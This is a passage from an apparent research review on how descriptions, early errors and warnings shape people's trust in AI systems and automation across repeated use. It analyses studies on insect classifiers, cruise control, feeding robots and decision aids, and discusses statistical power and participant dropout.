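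Fer and colleagues found that initial trust still predicted trust several sessions later, but they measured initial trust and did not assign it, so the link may only reflect people's general disposition to trust rather than a lasting effect of the first impression. They also trained and tested their model on the same people, so a person's initial rating may have improved the predictions by helping to identify that person. They left the first session out of the analysis because trust varied so much during it, although an introduction would probably have mattered most in that session.

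The design would suit a study of framing well because the three groups received very different amounts of evidence. By the last session, the first group had learned the AI's score on 120 images, and the second had seen the correct answers for 24. If Ines and Paul had priors worth 20 answers each, Bayesian updating would leave 14% of the initial gap between them in the first group and 45% in the second. In the third group, the ranking alone would give them no reason to converge.

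### When users can check one answer in ten

Most users get feedback on some answers but not all. Suppose Ines and Paul can check only one in ten of the assistant's answers and learn nothing from the rest. They need 20 informative observations to halve the gap between their estimates, so halving it takes 200 uses. In general, the number of uses needed to halve the gap is the strength of the prior (here, 20 observations) divided by the share of answers that people can check.

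Two hundred uses take 40 days at five questions a day, or more than a year at three a week. The next halving requires 40 more checked answers, which means another 400 uses. If Ines and Paul updated only half as much as Bayes' rule implies each time, as people did on average in the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the first halving alone would take 600 uses.

The calculation also assumes that the checked answers are typical of the rest. They will often be easier, since a user can look up a tax rate more readily than the right way to treat an unusual business expense. Suppose the assistant is right about 95% of the questions that Ines and Paul can check and 70% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 72.5%. After 20 checked answers, 19 of them right, Ines expects 92.5% and Paul 77.5%. The gap has halved as before, but Paul has gone from underestimating the assistant's accuracy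 to overestimating it. More checking of the same kind would narrow the gap but move Paul's estimate further above the assistant's actual accuracy.

For some questions, users cannot check an AI's advice however long they use it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that calibrating trust presupposes a way to judge whether an AI's outputs are correct, and a standard that stays the same. It points out that an AI may change its users' beliefs, preferences or goals, and with them the standard by which they judge it. If Ines asks the assistant whether to leave her firm, and the conversation changes what she wants from a job, being happy with her decision a year later would not prove that the advice was good.

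## Experiments on early errors, late errors and errors users were warned about

Users also form a first impression from the first few answers they see. Suppose Ines and Paul hear no introduction, and the tax assistant gives each of them the same ten answers, two of them wrong. Paul sees the wrong answers first and Ines sees them last. If Ines trusts the assistant more afterwards, the early answers counted for more than the late ones, which psychologists call a primacy effect. If Paul trusts it more, the late answers counted for more, which is called a recency effect.

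A Bayesian who gives every answer equal weight would show neither a primacy effect nor a recency effect, because Ines and Paul have both seen eight right answers out of ten. The delta rule predicts a recency effect, because it gives answers less weight as they get older. A primacy effect would therefore be the best sign of an anchor.

But a lasting effect of early experience on trust does not prove that a label can have one too. Users can dismiss a label such as "expert" as advertising, while an early error remains a fact about the system however well it does later. An early error also shows people what kind of mistake the system makes, and may lead them to check its later answers more closely. Most of the experiments below varied the order of errors and gave everyone the same description, so they can show whether early beliefs resist later evidence, but not whether a description alone can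 create such beliefs.

### Early errors and people who can recognise them

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each came with a name that an image classifier had supposedly chosen and highlighting on the parts of the picture that supported it. The classifier was right on 19 images and wrong on 21. Participants saw either all the right answers first or all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had at least a year of university coursework in entomology.

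Among people who knew entomology, those who saw the errors first gave much lower trust ratings on average. This difference could arise without a primacy effect. If a person's eight ratings simply matched the share of right answers so far, they would average 80% when the right answers came first and 17% when the wrong ones did. That share is 47.5% at the end of both orders, so only judgments made at the end can show whether people gave the first images too much weight.

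At the end, Nourani and colleagues asked everyone to estimate the classifier's accuracy. The entomologists who had seen the right answers first gave significantly higher estimates than those who saw the errors first, although both groups saw the same 40 images. The delta rule predicts the opposite. With a learning rate of 0.03 and a starting estimate of 50%, a person's final estimate would be 38% if the right answers came first and 59% if the errors came first.

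Trust also fell more easily than it rose. It dropped substantially among entomologists who saw the right answers first, but rose only slightly among those who saw the errors first, even though the classifier named the last 19 images they saw correctly. Only 8 of the 27 people in the errors-first group said their trust had increased, while 11 said they had never trusted the system. One noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

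The effect was less clear on the final trust questionnaire, where the difference between the two orders just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Confirmatory bias may also have affected the results, because the entomologists got no feedback. Some images were hard to identify, and an entomologist who had already lost trust in the classifier might have judged its later answers too harshly.

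The order made no significant difference for novices. They overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both cases, probably because they could not recognize its errors. If so, novices who saw 21 errors in a row never formed a bad first impression, and their results provide little evidence of how long one lasts.

### Good and bad sessions over a week

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, spread the errors over several days. Their 201 participants took part in three online sessions, two days apart. In each session they did two searches, looking through 12 houses for the only one that met a list of requirements. They could ask an AI system for a suggestion and check it against the requirements before submitting it. Both suggestions were right in a good session and wrong in a bad one. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the eight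 possible sequences of good and bad sessions, and measured trust with a 12-item questionnaire after each session.

People who had one good session followed by two bad ones reported higher average trust than people who had two bad sessions followed by a good one (p = 0.013). The researchers concluded that a good first impression is better for trust than a later repair. But they averaged the ratings from all three sessions, and an early good session can raise more of those ratings than a late one. The table shows the ratings that would result if people's trust exactly matched the share of suggestions that had been right so far.

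| Order of sessions | Share right so far, after each session | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 100%, 50%, 33% | 61% |
| Bad, good, bad | 0%, 50%, 33% | 28% |
| Bad, bad, good | 0%, 0%, 33% | 11% |
| Good, good, bad | 100%, 100%, 67% | 89% |
| Good, bad, good | 100%, 50%, 67% | 72% |
| Bad, good, good | 0%, 50%, 67% | 39% |

A person who remembered every session perfectly and did not anchor on the first would thus show the difference that Tolmeijer and colleagues found. If people had judged each session only on its own suggestions, all sequences with one good session would have had the same average. The result therefore supports the claim that trust carries over from one session to the next, but it does not show that the first session counts for more than it should.

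The three sequences with two good sessions did not differ significantly (p-values from 0.114 to 0.797), although the predicted values in the table are spread just as widely as for one good session. The researchers suggest that people may stop caring about the order once a system is right most of the time. But the trust analysis had only about 19 people per sequence after the researchers left out 26 who never used the system, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

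A fairer test would compare trust after the third session between groups whose last session was the same, such as "good, bad, good" and "bad, good, good". By then both groups have seen the same number of correct suggestions, so any difference in trust would come from the order of the sessions. Tolmeijer and colleagues compared only the groups' averages.

Their results within groups suggest that trust can recover from a bad start. In the "bad, good, good" group, trust rose significantly after the second session and again after the third. Participants may have thought that the system was learning. Trust might not have recovered if people had stopped using the system, but most kept trying it. After two bad sessions, 63% of those whose next session would be good still asked for a suggestion. Use declined in several groups, but it fell below half only among people whose suggestions were always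 wrong, from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last.

### Errors at the end

Other experiments suggest that late errors damage trust more than early ones. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were either looking for military security risks or protecting children from harmful images on social media. Participants then saw an AI classify 14 images, and for most of them it made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was severe or mild, and came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 once, after the last image.

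Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Averaged over both levels of severity, timing made little difference, with trust at 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. All the significant differences between individual groups were in the military scenario, where people who saw a severe error at the end gave ratings 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error.

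The best test of recency would compare a severe military error at the start with one at the end. Freel and colleagues do not list that comparison among their significant differences. With about 23 people in each of 16 groups, they may have missed a real effect. When they left out participants who saw no errors, timing still mattered (p = 0.047), but the evidence that it mattered more for severe errors weakened (p = 0.08).

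People who saw the error last rated their trust immediately afterwards, while people who saw it first saw 13 correct classifications before rating theirs. The late error may have reduced trust more only because no correct classifications followed it. Showing everyone another ten correctly classified images before asking about trust would have given people a chance to regain trust after the late error.

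Studies of robots disagree on whether early or late errors lower trust more. Freel and colleagues describe one study in which a robot's failure at the end of a task lowered trust more than an earlier failure, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors lowered trust more when they came at the beginning. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a third, by Desai and colleagues, in which early unreliability also lowered trust more than later unreliability.

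### Slow recovery after confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) placed a run of confident errors early in the session, but not at the start. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether it was right. For the control group, higher confidence generally went with correct answers throughout. Another group saw ten answers that followed this pattern, then five wrong answers with confidence scores of at least 70%, then 45 answers that followed the original pattern again.

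After the five confident errors, people bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that a single error had no clear effect and that more than five did not lower bets further.

Bets showed little sign of recovering, even with feedback on every answer. Up to the 40th question, people who had seen five confident errors bet 5.4 cents on average and the control group bet 6.6. After that, the averages were 5.3 and 6.8. Yet the people who had seen the errors got better at telling good answers from bad ones over the same period, going from 86% correct to 90%, close to the control group's 92%.

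The ten good answers at the start did not protect trust. But because the errors always came at the same point, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done more harm earlier or later. The bets also measured people's confidence in their own judgment of the AI, which is not quite the same as trust in the AI, since a person who was sure an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents on that.

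### Reliability that rises or falls

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 people judge whether each of 300 images was mostly orange or mostly blue. Participants received an automated recommendation for each image and saw the correct answer afterwards. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

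People who started with the perfect aid reported higher trust throughout. Neither group's trust changed significantly, even though the aid that started out perfect ended up no better than chance and the other ended up always right. Both aids were right 75% of the time overall, so people who weighted all the answers equally would have ended with the same trust in either. This looks like a strong primacy effect, and it persisted through hundreds of answers with feedback.

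However, nobody rated their trust before the first image, so part of the gap may have existed from the start. The analysis also seems to have treated the same person's ratings in different parts of the experiment as if they came from different people, which exaggerates the evidence. In the worst case, where each person's ratings never changed, a correct analysis would give a p-value of about 0.03 instead of less than 0.001.

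In a similar experiment without feedback, reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), another 80 people did the same colour task but gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. Trust was about the same whether the aid got better or worse. Holland and colleagues also summarise an even earlier experiment with the same pattern of changing accuracy, in which trust fell in both groups. The primacy effect therefore appeared in only one of the three experiments.

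In the 2024 experiment, people switched to the aid's answer more often as it became more accurate and less often as it became less accurate, although their trust did not follow its accuracy. They could have done this without noticing the change, because an accurate aid contradicts people mostly when they are wrong, which is also when they are likely to feel unsure and willing to switch.

### Why the results differ

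| Experiment | Errors | Feedback on each answer | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues | 21 of 40, all first or all last | No | Trust during use, estimated accuracy at the end | Primacy among entomologists |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Whole sessions | Users could check | Trust averaged over three sessions | Early good session better than late one, but only with one good session |
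| Freel and colleagues | 1 of 14 | No | Trust once, at the end | Late severe errors worst |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | 5 confident errors after 10 answers | Yes | Bets on every answer | Little recovery |
| Holland and Neyedli | Gradually more or fewer | Yes | Trust every 10 images | Primacy |
| Holland and colleagues | Gradually more or fewer | No | Trust every 10 images, switching | No order effect on trust |

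The timing of the measurement could explain much of the conflict. An average over the whole period favours a system that starts well, even among people who learn without bias. A single rating straight after the last answer favours a system that ends well, because a late error is still fresh and nothing has followed it. Tolmeijer and colleagues used an average and Freel and colleagues used a single final rating, so people in both studies could have reacted to errors in the same way.

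The number of errors also matters. An entomologist who sees 21 wrong names in a row has good reason to believe firmly that the classifier is useless, and that belief can affect how they interpret what comes later. Someone who sees one false alarm and then 13 correct classifications has good reason to forgive the error. A single early error hardly supports any belief about the classifier, so there may be nothing for a primacy effect to preserve.

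People must also be able to recognise the errors. Entomologists could, and so could participants who received feedback or could check a house against a list. The severity of an error may matter too, since a false alarm about a security threat suggests a more dangerous system than a false alarm about a holiday photograph.

In one recent experiment, the difficulty of the tasks where errors occurred seemed to matter less for reliance. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that people used a generative AI tool less after seeing more errors, but not significantly less when the errors were on easy tasks rather than hard ones. Errors on easy tasks did affect how well people expected the tool to perform, so measuring expectations and measuring use could produce different results for the same errors.

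If the first few answers can anchor trust, they may also weaken the label's effect. An assistant that is right 80% of the time will get its first two answers wrong for one user in 25. If that user had read "expert", the two errors might replace the label as the first impression, and the user's later lack of trust would be weak evidence of how long labels affect trust in general. Experiments on framing avoid this problem when they give everyone the same answers in the same order, but their results may then depend on that order.

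### Warnings before an error

A description can also prepare people for particular errors. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research in which users' willingness to accept an imperfect AI depended on how its expected errors were framed. A warning could make users more tolerant of errors in two ways. It might lower their initial trust, so that an error disappoints them less. Or it might leave initial trust unchanged but lead them to see the error as a known quirk instead of a sign that the whole system is unreliable.

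The 2019 driving-simulator research, in which a malfunction lowered trust only among unwarned drivers, helps to separate the two. In its second experiment, 47 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that overtook other vehicles on a motorway. Some learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car pull over and stop, and they experienced this once in a practice drive. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong. Halfway through the main drive, the car malfunctioned and stopped for about half of each group. The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale.

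| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | Next rating | End of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, no detailed warning | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Malfunction, detailed warning | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| No malfunction, no detailed warning | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| No malfunction, detailed warning | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

Trust fell by 0.47 points among the unwarned drivers and by only 0.08 among the warned ones. The warning did not noticeably lower trust at the start. Both groups averaged 4.85 before the practice drives. Afterwards, the warned drivers averaged 5.19 and the unwarned drivers 5.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

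This favours the second explanation. If a warning only lowered expectations, such a small difference in initial trust could hardly prevent most of the drop. The warned drivers probably saw the stop as the car dealing with a problem they knew about.

The explanation may have been the part of the warning that helped. In the first experiment of the same research, all 31 drivers experienced a malfunction in practice, but nobody explained its cause. When the car malfunctioned again in the main drive, trust still fell from 5.69 to 5.06 among the drivers it happened to. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differed in other ways.

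The groups that experienced the malfunction in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people. The researchers found a significant dip and recovery in trust among unwarned drivers but not among warned drivers, and did not directly test whether the two patterns differed. The warning also protected trust only briefly, since unwarned drivers had almost regained their earlier trust by the next rating and trusted the car about as much as warned drivers did by the end of the drive. The malfunction was a harmless stop, and a warning might have a larger or smaller effect after a crash or repeated faults.

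A larger experiment found that disclosing a model's limits can be associated with higher trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK review 15 cases from an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each case included a cancer score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the image regions that influenced it. Each person received one of five introductions at random. The first gave no examples, the second gave examples of confident predictions, the third gave examples of unconfident ones, and the fourth gave both. The fifth also gave both, and showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction.

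People who had seen these limits rated their trust in the individual predictions at 0.73 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for people who had seen no examples. But the two groups also differed in how much they knew about the system, as in Madhavan's comparison of a described and an undescribed luggage aid.

The group that saw both kinds of example but not the limits is a better comparison. Its average was about 0.71, not significantly different from 0.73, so the warning itself had no clear effect on trust. General trust in the AI after the task did not depend reliably on the introduction either, once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for pre-existing differences.

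The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in raw trust ratings, and adding the introduction explained another 5.4%. The gap was much wider for calibration, where the set explained about 31% and the introduction about 3%. But the researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases those people saw. That performance differed between sets, so the set would affect the distance even if everybody gave the same ratings.

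Participants never learned which lesions were cancerous. They could notice a low reliability score, but they could not tell when the AI made the kind of mistake they had been warned about. The experiment therefore could not show whether the disclosure would have made them more tolerant of a missed cancer.

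## Repeated-session experiments that vary the introduction

In the 2019 driving-simulator research, a warning affected trust just after a malfunction but made little difference by the end of the drive. A single drive cannot show what happens when drivers meet the same fault again a week later. Giving people different introductions to the same system and bringing them back for several sessions comes closest to testing whether framing effects survive repeated use, but few researchers have done this. Tolmeijer and colleagues, for example, ran three sessions but varied the system's errors rather than its introduction.

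### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

The fullest example is a driving-simulator experiment that Beggiato and Krems published in 2013. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes it in more detail. The experiment used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car when necessary to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

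The researchers chose 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the cruise control, which covered the problems they would meet. Another read an idealised description that left those problems out. The third read an over-critical description, which added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using the same cruise control.

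The drivers also worked on a visual task during each drive. The researchers used the rate at which drivers completed the task to measure their awareness of the situation, because a driver who expects trouble should spend less time on it.

| Description | Beliefs about the system | Trust | Attention to the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The standard for the other groups | Rose steadily | Increased before problems from the start |
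| Idealised | Moved towards the correct group's | Fell steadily, without recovering | Increased before problems only once drivers had met them |
| Over-critical | Moved towards the correct group's | Started lower, then rose steadily | Had already declined by the second drive for problems that never occurred |

Experience therefore corrected the false beliefs but did not restore the idealised group's trust. These drivers had started with slightly more trust than the correctly informed group. After the first drive they knew enough about the problems to look up from the other task in time, but their trust kept falling. The framing effect reversed and stayed reversed for the rest of the six weeks.

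If trust is simply an estimate of how well a system works, it is hard to explain why the group given the more flattering description ended up trusting the car much less than the others did. Neither Bayesian updating nor the delta rule predicts this. Contrast theory fits better if the drivers kept comparing the car with the original description instead of with what they had come to expect.

Beggiato suggests that trust and acceptance suffer more when correcting beliefs takes more mental effort. But the over-critical group also began with false beliefs, and its trust rose. The suggestion holds only if forgetting a problem that never appears takes less effort than learning about one that does.

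The drivers may also have had a good reason for their low trust. Someone who discovers that a description left out several faults may wonder what else it left out. A correctly informed driver, who has seen each fault occur as described, has less reason to expect further surprises. The two groups could then disagree about what other faults to expect, even if they agreed about every fault they had already met.

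Researchers could test this by varying who wrote the idealised description. If drivers suspect concealment, leaving out the faults should reduce trust more when the description comes from the manufacturer, who must have known about them, than when it comes from a new owner who had not yet encountered them. If drivers are only disappointed, it should matter less who wrote the description.

The problems may also have been more alarming for the idealised group. On the first drive, the correctly informed drivers were already paying attention when a problem arose, while the others were busier with the visual task. The introduction may have changed what people experienced as well as how they interpreted it, as it may have in the motorway emergency in the 2018 experiment.

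In the 2019 research, by contrast, unwarned drivers almost regained their trust within a single drive. They had experienced one harmless stop, whereas Beggiato and Krems's drivers repeated the same route with the same system, so they probably met the same problems each time. People may regain trust after an isolated fault they weren't warned about, but not after a recurring one.

### Warnings about faults that never appear

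The over-critical description did less long-term harm. It lowered trust only at first, and the invented problems tended to drop out of people's picture of the system. That is good when a warning is false, but real warnings about rare faults may fade in the same way. By the second drive, people were already giving less attention to problems they had read about but not encountered. Yet a fault that occurs on one drive in a hundred will be absent from three drives 97% of the time, so three drives without it are very weak evidence that it does not exist.

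This complicates the suggestion that a claim lasts longer if ordinary use never tests it. Drivers who never encountered a certain fault stopped thinking about it, whereas a user who never learns whether a chatbot cares about them might go on believing that it does. Perhaps this is because a companion app's manner reminds users of the claim in every conversation, while nothing on an uneventful drive reminds drivers of a rare sensor fault. Beggiato recommends periodically reminding drivers of a system's limits, for example on the car's display.

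### How quickly trust settles

In a later study on real roads, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control (ACC) read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust rose quickly at first and levelled off at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, by which time they had driven 185 km in about 3.5 hours. It did not decline afterwards, although limits that the drivers never encountered again faded from their mental model of the system.

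Beggiato and colleagues found that trust followed the power law of learning, in which each session adds less than the one before. If the gap between a driver's current and final trust is inversely proportional to the number of drives, for example, it halves by the second drive, again by the fourth, and again by the eighth. This pattern resembles Bayesian updating more than a delta rule. But averaging delta-rule learners with different learning rates produces a similar slowdown, so the rule that individual drivers follow cannot be inferred from the shape of the group's curve.

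Every driver in this study read the same manual, so it shows how fast trust in a well-described system settles, not how fast a framing effect fades. It does help in judging the simulator experiment, whose three drives totalled 168 km, slightly less than the distance over which the informed drivers' trust was still changing on the road. The idealised group's trust might have stopped falling, or even recovered, if the experiment had continued for another five drives.

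The length of a study can change its conclusion, even within one afternoon. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) first ran a 30-minute experiment in which the description of an automated aid affected how much people depended on it. The effect lasted throughout the experiment, despite the aid's failures.

The researchers then developed a new task, the simulated warehouse that Spain describes, in which an automated aid told people when a truck was full. One description called the aid an untested prototype that would make some errors, and another called it a proven system that would make none. Sixty younger and 60 older adults took part in a session of about 80 minutes. In the first 20 minutes, when the aid was right 90% of the time, the younger adults' dependence on it averaged 58% after the favourable description and 40.5% after the unfavourable one. This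 gap stayed fairly stable over those 20 minutes, so a shorter experiment might have suggested that the description's effect was permanent. The gap disappeared later in the session, and people's behaviour then depended on what kind of errors the aid made when it raised an alert.

### Stated reliability over several days

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers varied the reliability figure that participants read before using an automated aid, in one experiment lasting two days and another lasting four. Participants did two tasks at once with help from the aid, which was right 75% of the time. Some read that it was 90% reliable, others 75% and others 60%. Before they used it, their expectations matched the figure they had read.

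In results published in 2015, people who had read 60% continued to underestimate the automation until the end of both experiments, while the estimates of those who had read 90% no longer differed significantly from the true figure after the first day. This is unusually direct evidence of anchoring, because participants were estimating a quantity with a known correct value and the low figure still seemed to pull their estimates down after four days.

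The high figure may also have had a lasting effect. Suppose everyone underestimates how often the automation is right by five percentage points, because errors are more noticeable than correct answers, and each false figure still shifts estimates five points in its own direction. People who read the true figure, 75%, would then estimate 70%, those who read 60% would estimate 65%, and those who read 90% would estimate 75%. Because the last group's estimate would be correct, the high figure would seem to have lost its effect, even though it shifted estimates as much as the low one. Comparing the groups that read false figures with the people who read the true one would show whether the high figure's effect had really faded more than the low figure's.

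The stated figures made little difference to how much people used the automation. Use generally stayed the same or increased with experience. As in the 2022 speed-dating experiment, a stated figure could affect people's estimates without affecting their behaviour, perhaps because even the lowest estimates were high enough to make the automation seem worth using.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those for cruise control, where the flattering description had the lasting effect. That effect was on trust, while beliefs about the system converged. The unflattering descriptions also differed in how easily people could check them. A driver can notice that a particular problem has never come up, but a user has to keep some kind of count to tell 60% from 75%.

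### A robot's reputation over 28 imagined days

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat. Participants first watched a randomly assigned video of the robot preparing food successfully or badly, and read randomly assigned customer reviews that were enthusiastic or disappointed.

On each of the 28 days, participants chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and interesting facts, and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the robot and call for help. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed on three days in a row, and the cat died unless the participant checked in time. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 before the trip and after each week.

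| Group | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4, after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Good reviews | 5.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | 2.98 |
| Bad reviews | 4.7 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | 3.87 |
| Successful demonstration | 6.5 | 7.6 | No significant difference | 8.2 | No significant difference |
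| Failed demonstration | 3.5 | 6.8 | No significant difference | 7.3 | No significant difference |

Good reviews raised trust slightly at the start and made no significant difference during the weeks of success, but people who had read them trusted the robot less after it failed. The effect of the reviews changed significantly over the five ratings, so the reversal is unlikely to be only noise. If the experiment had ended after the third week, the reviews would have seemed irrelevant. The pattern is consistent with the reviews affecting people's tolerance of errors.

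Slightly more people lost their cat in the group with good reviews (61% against 55%), but this can explain little of the reversal. Even if losing the cat lowered trust by three points compared with saving it, this would account for only about 0.2 of the 0.89-point difference between the groups.

The demonstration had a much larger initial effect than the reviews. The gap it created shrank from 3.0 points to 0.8 after a week of success, and was 0.9 after three weeks. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that people largely neglected the reviews and the demonstration, or that the effects were temporary. That conclusion seems too strong for the demonstration, since about 30% of its original effect remained just before the robot failed. The effect did not clearly reverse after the failure.

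Neither the reviews nor the demonstration significantly affected how often participants checked on the robot. As their trust in it rose, checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. Participants saw whether the robot had fed the cat only when they checked, so on average they saw about eight of the 21 feedings in the first three weeks.

However, the 28 days were imaginary, and participants made all 28 decisions in a single session. They had no time to forget the reviews, hear other people's opinions or get used to having the robot at home. The experiment can show how trust responds to a run of successes followed by a failure, but not whether a first impression lasts for a month. Participants said they had behaved much as they would in reality, but their decisions put no real cat at risk.

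### Few comparable experiments with language models

Few experiments seem to randomly vary how a language-model assistant is introduced and then follow the same people over several sessions. Recent studies tend to do only one or the other. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) randomly assigned participants to try an AI assistant for Reddit that performed either one function or three, but measured trust only once, after a single use.

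*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students before and after they first used an AI coding assistant, and again after extended use. After a lecture that introduced the assistant, 49.3% trusted it more and 16.9% trusted it less. Increases in trust were more common after immediate use, and decreases were more common after extended use. This could mean that the students were too impressed at first, but the study did not compare groups that received different introductions, so it cannot show whether the introduction contributed to the later decline.

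Driving studies have continued to vary the introduction, though not always over several sessions. In *The impact of a priori information on drivers' mental models*, 45 people read either complete or incomplete information about a partly self-driving car, but they took only one 30-minute simulated drive. *From Concept to Action* cites four further studies, published between 2018 and 2021, of how drivers' beliefs develop after descriptions that vary in accuracy.

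Most of the evidence from people who came back on different days comes from Beggiato and Krems and from Barg-Walkow and Rogers, who used simple automation more than a decade ago. Their designs also relied on the system staying the same. That is harder to guarantee for six weeks with a commercial chatbot, because the developer may replace the underlying model during the study.

### What a small sample can detect

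A framing effect can seem to disappear because a study is too small to detect what is left of it. Researchers describe a study's sensitivity by its *power*, the probability that it will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. The usual target is 80%. For two groups of equal size and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

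n = 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

| People per group | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 17, as in the cruise-control experiment | 1.0 |
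| 55, as for each kind of review of the feeding robot | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.40 |
| 560 | 0.17 |

The last row corresponds to an eta squared of 0.007, the effect of stated accuracy on agreement that remained after feedback in the first speed-dating experiment. An experiment with 17 people per group would almost certainly miss an effect that small. Even if two such groups had the same average trust, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would run from −0.7 to 0.7 standard deviations.

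Low power can make a lasting effect look temporary. If an introduction creates a difference of 0.8 standard deviations and half of it remains after six weeks, an experiment with 17 people per group would have about a 62% chance of finding a significant difference at the first measurement and only about a 20% chance at the last. Many such experiments would report an effect at the start and none at the end.

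The researchers detected a fall in the idealised group's trust, so low power is no reason to dismiss that result, though small samples tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Low power is a bigger problem for the finding that the over-critical group caught up with the correctly informed group, because that finding depends on not detecting a difference, and a moderate gap could have remained.

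The robot's reviews had an effect of about 0.39 standard deviations before the trip. With 55 people per group, a test of each later rating would have had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the non-significant results in the first three weeks are also weak evidence that the reviews had stopped mattering.

To show that an effect has nearly disappeared, researchers have to decide in advance what size of difference is negligible, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. They would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of more than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, even if the true difference were zero.

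Researchers can also remove some of the variation between individuals by measuring people's general trust in automation before the introduction. If general trust correlates at 0.5 with later trust in the system, adjusting for it reduces the number of people needed by a quarter, from 560 to 420 per group in the last row of the table.

### People who drop out

Studies with several sessions also lose participants. If a tenth of the remaining participants leave after each session, only 66% are left by the fifth, so researchers would have to start with about 850 people per group to finish with 560. Mayer and colleagues cite a small sample and a large loss of data as reasons not to draw firm conclusions from their 30-minute experiment, and keeping people for six weeks is much harder.

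Random dropout makes a study less precise, but dropout caused by the introduction can reverse its result. Suppose researchers tell 100 people that an assistant is an expert and another 100 that it is still learning. After a month, everyone in the "learner" group would rate their trust at 65 out of 100. In the "expert" group, 75 people would rate it at 70 and 25 badly disappointed people would rate it at 40, for a true average of 62.5. If 20 of the disappointed people leave before the last questionnaire, the average among the remaining 80 is about 68. The researchers would report that the "expert" label still raised trust, when it had lowered it.

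Dropout can also hide a difference between the groups. If everyone who comes to distrust the assistant leaves, only satisfied users will remain in both groups. Their average trust may be almost the same even if one description drove away twice as many people as the other. The difference in dropout would itself be a framing effect on behaviour.

Participants can stop using the system without leaving the study. Someone who abandons an assistant after a week can still answer a questionnaire about it a month later, and their opinion matters because disuse is one way a framing effect can last. Researchers should therefore keep surveying these participants, keep them in their assigned group, and report how many people left the study from each group and how much they trusted the system when they last answered.

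## Studies of people using AI over weeks and months

Researchers who follow people's use of AI for weeks or months usually study how it affects their wellbeing, learning or safety. Few of them randomly vary how they introduce the system, so their results bear on framing only indirectly. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between controlled trials and field studies. Controlled trials can isolate the effect of one feature, but they typically last only weeks, lose participants, and may change how people behave, since participants know their conversations are logged. Field studies capture ordinary use but cannot separate the AI's effects from those of other events.

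### Humanlike behaviour in every conversation

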